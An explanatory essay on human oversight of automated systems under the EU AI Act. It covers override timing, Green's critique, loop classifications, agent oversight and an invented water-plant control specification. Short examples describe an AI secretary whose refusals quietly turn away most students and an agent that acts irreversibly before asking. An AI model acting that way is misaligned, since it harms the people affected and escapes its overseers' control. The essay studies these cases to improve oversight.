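One person can both approve decisions and oversee the system, but the two roles may conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who wants to invite only the best candidates and must also make sure that the software treats applicants fairly. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her wish to invite the best candidates discourages her from correcting it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks for patterns across many decisions,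 or software that shows the decision-maker where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Each of the three imaginary banks would have to justify its form of oversight. Bank A's gate would be effective only if the officer had the file, enough time and the authority to disagree. Bank B's override would not protect the 252 applicants whose files the staff have no time to check. Bank C has no live override, but Article 14 also mentions the ability to *reverse* an output, so the bank could argue that its staff can withdraw a wrong refusal the next morning and offer the loan. That argument is fair for loans, but it would fail for an insulin dose, which nobody can take back.

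### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail | Closest match in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | The stop button is broken | Overriding, stopping and having authority |
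| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A doctor signs denials without the patients' files | Understanding limits, interpreting outputs and training |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it through | Watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that her mind wanders | Overriding, stopping and resisting automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A racist overseer marks down applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly | No direct match |

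One missing condition is enough to make oversight ineffective. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives an example from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but however well its members understood the problem, they lacked causal power, meaning they could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

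Sterz and colleagues call Article 14's list of abilities a loose collection. It mixes concrete abilities, such as using a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits. The only bias it names is automation bias, and it doesn't mention the system's input. For example, a loan officer could interpret a score correctly without knowing that the software had read someone else's payslip.

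The missing condition, fitting intentions, is hard to legislate for because the law mostly governs what people do. But an employer can affect an officer's intentions. If she has to file a report every time she overrides the software, she may stop overriding it, even when she thinks it is wrong.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, extend the analysis from one person to an organisation. They divide oversight into three layers, which they illustrate with medical imaging:

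- In *real-time* oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient.
- In *systemic* oversight, developers track the AI's performance over many patients and retrain it if it gets worse.
- In *compliance* oversight, a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

The framework also breaks monitoring and intervention into five preconditions. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. She must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. Different preconditions were missing in earlier failures. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, so the information was not available. Citigroup's covering desk received alerts but didn't work out what they meant.

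Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The two-person biometric check could have the same weakness, which is another reason the two people should work separately. The exercise shows that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but it did not measure whether overseers who use it catch more errors. Baum co-wrote both this framework and the paper by Sterz and colleagues, so their agreement with Baum and Laux is not independent support.

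### Overriding a machine that acts in a tenth of a second

The fourth ability listed in Article 14 is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use a system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Suppose a grid company installs an AI controller that disconnects a power line a tenth of a second after it detects a dangerous fault. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the disconnection, 10 to judge it and 5 to act, for a total of 20 seconds, which is 200 times as long as the controller takes.

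| Ability | Can the operator do it? |
|---|---|
| Decide not to use the controller | Yes, beforehand, if conventional relays can take over |
| Disregard its output | No, because the controller acts without her |
| Override its output before it takes effect | No |
| Reverse its output | Yes, by reconnecting the line, unless the damage spreads within 20 seconds |

An override button would make no difference here. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to affect the outcome a "pseudo-option", and they note that a person may be unable to use an override that is available for only a split second. Under normal conditions, reconnecting the line is a real option. But if the disconnection overloads a second line, which trips ten seconds later, the operator won't have reconnected the first line in time to prevent it.

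Whether the company could lawfully use this controller depends on how courts read "during the period in which they are in use". If the phrase means that a person must be able to correct each output before it does harm, the controller does not comply. If it means the months in which the controller is in service, engineers can oversee it by limiting which lines it may disconnect, reviewing each disconnection and changing the limits. Article 14's allowance for proportionate measures supports the second reading, and so does safety, because a slower response could let the fault spread. Gaube and colleagues also expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which might need guardrails that people set before deployment.

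The second reading also carries a risk, because if setting limits were enough, a company could describe almost any automatic system as overseen. People would have to actually check and revise the limits, as Baum and Laux require.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green criticised human oversight policies in a 2022 article on government algorithms. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many call for limits on fully automated decisions or stress human discretion. He objects that these policies rely on an ability people may not have. If overseers often miss a machine's errors, requiring an overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable without correcting its flaws. This criticism fits Cigna's unread denials. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes the argument more bluntly about Article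 14, claiming that there is no evidence that oversight works.

Oversight can also shift blame onto the person doing the overseeing. Gaube and colleagues cite M. C. Elish, who compared people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a bank gives an officer 100 proposed refusals an hour, or 36 seconds each, and she confirms one that is based on another person's debts. She can be blamed because her name is on the decision, even though the bank set the pace and the software mixed up the records.

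Green would instead require institutions to have evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do so. To count its radiologists as a safeguard, a hospital would have to show that they catch the software's mistakes, not just that they look at every scan. The mammogram experiment would count against such a claim, because even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong.

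Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that it would be premature to give up on oversight before defining what makes it effective. In some studies, people did catch automated errors. Better design can also help. In one method, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it. If it has several, a person picks one. For certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from this set.

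Their definition also bears on blame, and they argue that an overseer is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An officer with 36 seconds for each file may lack epistemic access, so the fault would lie largely with the bank. They caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules, and an employer could still discipline her. But the AI Act requires the deployer, here the bank, to provide competent and properly supported overseers, which makes it harder for the bank to treat her mistake as hers alone.

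The Act also addresses part of Green's concern about legitimising flawed systems. Adding a person doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules, and the system must meet the other requirements as well as the one for oversight. The Act doesn't go as far as Green would, though, because Article 14 doesn't specify what evidence would show that oversight is effective. Gaube and colleagues point out that the legal requirement is hard to turn into measurable criteria, and that standard tests may not capture how people, software and organisations affect one another. For example, a provider could test whether officers notice planted errors in a quiet office without learning whether they would notice them at the end of a shift with 200 files still waiting.

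## Classifying control when there is no single moment of decision

A bank refuses a loan at a particular time, so one can ask who could have stopped the refusal. Many automated systems have no single moment of decision. The loop labels can still describe them, but only after somebody has chosen which stretch of activity to label, and that choice can change which label applies.

### Four forms of the problem

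In *continuous control*, a system such as an insulin pump makes so many small adjustments that none is worth reviewing by itself. In a *chain of stages*, several steps could each count as the decision, such as SCHUFA's credit score and the bank's refusal to lend. With a *rule set once and applied many times*, a person makes the decision before the individual cases arise, as when an analyst approves a fraud rule that later blocks a student's payment. In a *long run of agent steps*, each step can be reasonable even if the combined result is something nobody would have approved.

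*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research group leader whose AI secretary answers messages and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. There is a good reason for each refusal, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most refusals go to the people she is supposed to supervise. Suppose 50 people ask for a meeting in one week, 15 of them students, and the secretary declines 12 students and 4 others. It has turned away 80% of the students and 11% of everyone else, a pattern no single refusal would show.

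Such a pattern is harder to notice than a fault in continuous control. An insulin pump's doses all affect blood glucose, which a sensor can measure. No one measures the secretary's refusals as a whole unless the group leader thought beforehand to count them by type of sender.

### Labelling each part separately

Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, and they label each part separately. For a car that needs the driver's approval to change lanes but not to choose a route, they label lane changes and route choice separately.

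This works well for the fraud rule, because approving the rule and blocking a payment are clearly different processes, but less well when the parts affect each other. Suppose the car picks a route that requires three lane changes within 400 metres, at 100 kilometres an hour. The driver must confirm all three in just over 14 seconds. She is still a gate for each lane change, but the car's choice of route has left her little time to check each one.

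Harm that builds up across many steps is also easy to miss. The group leader could list "a week's refusals" as a process and check it every Friday, but she would first have to suspect that the refusals form a pattern.

Baum and colleagues therefore propose that the person in charge of an agent write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. She then inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and lets it run again. The agenda has four kinds of content, shown here with invented entries for the secretary.

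| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep mornings free for research |
| Limits of authority | Send an unpublished manuscript to no more than two people |
| Considerations to weigh | Supervising students matters more than press interviews |
| When to ask a person | Before declining a third student in one week |

The last entry would have stopped the agent before the third of its twelve refusals and put the group leader in the loop at that point, so she would have combined advance limits with an approval gate. Baum and colleagues add that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism, such as a block on sending attachments, makes the agent follow it.

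The proposal is a philosophical account, not an experimental result. It also can't prevent harms that nobody has foreseen. An inspection would reveal the pattern only after the first week's refusals had gone out. That delay is tolerable for meetings but not for payments that the agent cannot reverse.

### Counting the questions a machine asks

Chiodo and colleagues base their three classes of human involvement on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve in principle. In this theory, a *reduction* is a way of solving one problem by using answers to another. In the three classes, a person supplies those answers, for example to a program that draws up the night rota for a hospital ward.

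| Class | Mathematical counterpart | What the rota program does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | A *total function*: every input has a result, and the person's answers don't affect it | Shows the ward manager one rota, which she can use or scrap |
| Endpoint action | A *many-one reduction*: the machine turns the problem into one question, and the answer is the result | Shows her three rotas and publishes the one she picks |
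| Involved interaction | A *Turing reduction*: the machine can keep asking, calculate between questions and choose each question in light of earlier answers | Asks who wants to swap shifts, redraws the rota, asks whether one nurse can work two nights running, and so on |

Counting only "real" queries is meant to stop a company from creating the appearance of human involvement with questions that change nothing.

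Whether a query is real can depend on the rest of the computation. In an example from Chiodo and colleagues, a machine tries to find a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. Whatever the answer, *n* could still be any whole number, so this query is not real. It then asks whether *k* is even. The two answers together determine whether *n* is even, so the second query is real. Without the query about *m*, the query about *k* would not have been real either. So an auditor can't judge the queries one at a time. A machine could also make a real query and then ignore the answer.

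The mathematics also treats some very different tasks as nearly the same. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions can be replaced by a single choice from

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 options.

A ward manager can answer 20 questions, but she can't compare a million rotas.

The classes suit chains and agents, which can ask separate questions, but are less informative about continuous control. Chiodo and colleagues also count a person's uninvited interventions as queries. An insulin pump user who can change her target at any time is therefore arguably in an involved interaction, even during a night when she sleeps through every dose.

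The classes also do not measure how much time a person has to intervene. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues class the arrangement as trivial monitoring, because the driver could take over but could not otherwise influence the software. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before it. It first warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is about a person's reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. A warning at the first detection would have given the driver 28 times as long, but the arrangement would still have been trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient reaction time separately, as one of the ways human involvement can fail.

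They generally favour involved interaction, since each question reveals something about how the machine is reaching its result. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If the ward manager answered 15 questions and the rota left the ward short of nurses, it may be impossible to tell which answer caused the shortage.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish measures by their timing and purpose. *Control*, such as a programmed limit on a dose, is part of running the system and aims to prevent failures before or during operation. *Oversight*, such as a yearly audit, is either a matter of policy and governance or happens after the event. It mostly detects failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time.

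This distinction doesn't require a moment of decision, so it applies to a pump or an agent as well as a loan. It also makes clear that finding a problem doesn't stop it. But timing alone doesn't separate the two categories, because Manheim and Homewood also use "active oversight" for a person who watches in real time and steps in.

Limits set in advance give people control only if the designers know the system and the situations it will meet. This is realistic for a car's fuel injector, which works too fast for anyone to supervise, but much less realistic for an agent with an open-ended task.

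A field study of a university statistics course shows that people can oversee an AI system while having little control over it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before it changed what students saw, so the course used the feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference, even after the researchers improved their review software.

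Eight tutors on one course are a small group, so the lecturer was sensible to be cautious. Still, a company could run a similar arrangement for years and truthfully report that people review its system's outputs. Those reviews would count as after-the-fact review, as defined for the imaginary banks, only if they changed later outputs.

### Changing the level during operation

In *adjustable autonomy*, also called variable autonomy, the degree of human involvement changes while the system is in use. Manheim and Homewood think it could be useful where a person can understand the situation and exercise judgement quickly enough. They add that it blurs their distinction, since the person's role can range from stepping in only when necessary to making every substantive decision.

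Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that interventions should be temporary. While a car parks itself, the driver might pause it until some children have passed, steer briefly to keep off the soil around a tree, or tell the car to turn sooner this time. The automation then resumes, and the car makes this clear to her, so she can't forget to switch it back on.

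Herrmann extends the idea to systems that decide separate cases. If software recommends replacing an industrial pump because its pressure fluctuates, the plant operator can reject the warning or temporarily raise its threshold. She can also look up past failures and check whether the software would still have predicted them with the higher threshold. An automatic expiry date for such changes might have helped Citigroup, whose staff loosened a trading limit during the pandemic and then did not review it for two years.

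The level of human control can also change over months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Utah's prescription pilot also relaxes its approval requirements, but after a set number of patients rather than at a set level of performance.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways a review can start during an agent's run. The designers may have set a checkpoint in advance, the agent may ask for help because it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates the agents may detect unusual behaviour or rising costs. The checkpoint and the coordinating software matter most when the agent is wrong but does not detect its error.

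If an agent paused all its work for each review, the delays would tempt companies to remove the approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the risky action and the steps that depend on it. An agent organising a conference could draft the programme while it waits for approval to pay a €5,000 deposit on a hall, but it should not send invitations that name the hall until the payment is approved.

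The pause has to come before any step that nobody can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action has notified the person but not given her control. A log entry that says only "human consulted" doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the log should also record when the action took effect.

When a system's autonomy is adjustable, a single label for the whole system is inaccurate. A person may be in the loop at ten o'clock and on the loop at eleven. She needs to know which applies, or she may wait for an approval request that never comes.

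### Who draws the boundary

All of these methods let a company that wants a flattering label draw the boundary of the process around a step that has a person in it. Manheim and Homewood illustrate the problem with a factory in which an automated line makes products and a human inspector accepts or rejects them. One can describe the same machines and the same inspection work as an automated system with separate human oversight, or as one larger system with a human in the loop.

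Manheim and Homewood regard this choice as a management decision, not just a matter of wording, because it can affect how people run the system. If the inspector counts as separate, for instance, the production manager may feel less responsible for defects the inspector misses.

One remedy is to set the boundaries of the process by its effect on the person harmed, so that it starts with the first step that affects them and ends when the harm reaches them. For the student with the blocked payment, the process runs from his payment order to the block, and no human was in the loop. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in the SCHUFA case when it looked beyond the bank's answer in order to protect applicants. For the research group's students, the process is the whole series of refusals, so the remedy also covers harm that builds up.

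A system can harm different people in different ways. A fraud rule may block a student's legitimate payment and let a pensioner's payment to a scammer go through. Each case needs a separate process, and a bank can't foresee every kind of victim.

Attaching each label to a named risk also helps. Manheim and Homewood provide a form for documenting a safeguard, with entries for what the method is, when it applies, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. A company that can only write "human in the loop" could not complete most of these entries.

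Measuring results is another option. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes and whether the system recovers. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple score for cases where nothing better exists, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers cover 60% of a system's faults, detect 80% of those and correct 90% of the ones they detect, the score is

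0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.432.

But a company could redefine the system to leave out the part that reviewers don't cover. Coverage would rise to 100% and the score to 0.72, although the same faults would still reach the same people. To prevent this, the count of faults has to include those found in other ways, such as through customers' complaints.

Classification is best started from the effect on the person harmed, because a company cannot change who was hurt by redrawing its diagrams. The form and the measurements can then show how much control anyone had within the boundary this effect sets. An outside reviewer should check all three, since the company has an interest in the result.

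### A control specification for a water plant

This example and its figures are invented and are not guidance for a real plant. A town's water plant adds chlorine to kill germs. A controller measures the chlorine level where the water leaves the plant and adjusts the dose every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. The target is 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L), and water above 3.0 mg/L must not enter the town's pipes.

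The specification covers one risk, too much chlorine. Too little would need a specification of its own.

| | One ten-second adjustment | The chlorine level over an hour | A change of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action | The controller changes the dose | The controller goes on dosing | The old settings stay |
| Advance limits | The dose rises by at most 0.01 mg/L | Dosing stops automatically at 2.6 mg/L | The target stays between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L |
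| Alarm | None | A separate sensor reads 1.5 mg/L | A message to the manager about each proposed change |
| Intervention window | None in practice | 25 minutes from the alarm | No deadline |
| Safe fallback | Keep the last dose for up to a minute if the sensor sends no data | Stop dosing, close the outlet and supply the town from a storage tank for six hours | Return to the last approved settings |
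| Responsible person | Control engineer | Operator on shift | Plant manager |
| Review interval | Monthly | Weekly, and after every alarm | Every six months, and after any change of equipment or staffing |
| Position of the person | Out of the loop | On the loop | In the loop |

The dangerous fault is the controller's sensor sticking at a low reading. The controller then raises the dose by the maximum of 0.01 mg/L every ten seconds, or 0.06 mg/L a minute. The alarm needs a separate sensor because the faulty one would not show the rise. Water takes five minutes to flow from the dosing point to the outlet, so the level there keeps rising for five minutes after dosing stops.

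Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the operator takes two minutes to notice the alarm, eight to test a sample by hand, one to decide and two to shut off the chlorine. With the five minutes for the water to flow through, she needs

2 + 8 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 18 minutes.

The plant considers two alarm thresholds. The table ignores the automatic stop, to show what the operator could do without it.

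| Alarm threshold | Time until the level reaches 3.0 mg/L | Can she act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 mg/L | (3.0 − 2.4) ÷ 0.06 = 10 minutes | No, she is 8 minutes too late |
| 1.5 mg/L | (3.0 − 1.5) ÷ 0.06 = 25 minutes | Yes, with 7 minutes to spare |

She has the same training, authority and shut-off valve in both cases, but she has a working override only with the lower threshold.

The lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If ordinary variation sets off the alarm four times a week, she will investigate about 200 false alarms a year and may stop testing the samples. The plant could sound the alarm only after the level has stayed above 1.5 mg/L for two minutes. That would filter out brief peaks and still leave her five minutes to spare.

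If the operator doesn't respond, the automatic stop acts at 2.6 mg/L. The level rises another 0.3 mg/L while the water flows through, to a peak of 2.9 mg/L. The staff then have six hours under the fallback to repair the sensor before the storage tank runs out. The controller stays off until the operator restarts it, so she is an approval gate for the restart.

Both safeguards depend on the limit for a single adjustment. If the engineer doubled it to 0.02 mg/L, the level could rise by 0.12 mg/L a minute. The operator would have 12.5 minutes instead of 25, and the automatic stop would let the level peak at 3.2 mg/L. A tight limit also slows necessary corrections. If a storm washes dirt into the water and the plant suddenly needs 0.6 mg/L more chlorine, the controller takes ten minutes to add it.

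A level of 1.4 mg/L could last for months without setting off the alarm. The weekly review should therefore include the average level as well as the alarms, just as the group leader needs a weekly count of refusals.

The column about the chlorine level over an hour best describes a resident's protection, because for her the process runs from the dosing point to her tap. The plant could still truthfully advertise that its manager approves every change to the chlorine settings.

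That protection can change even if the equipment doesn't. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car designed to rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which its owner later uses to transport children. Suppose the town puts one operator in charge of two water plants, 20 minutes apart. If the alarm sounds while she is at the other plant, she needs 38 minutes but has only 25. The automatic stop still protects the residents, but whenever she is at the other plant, she is out of the loop for the rising chlorine level.
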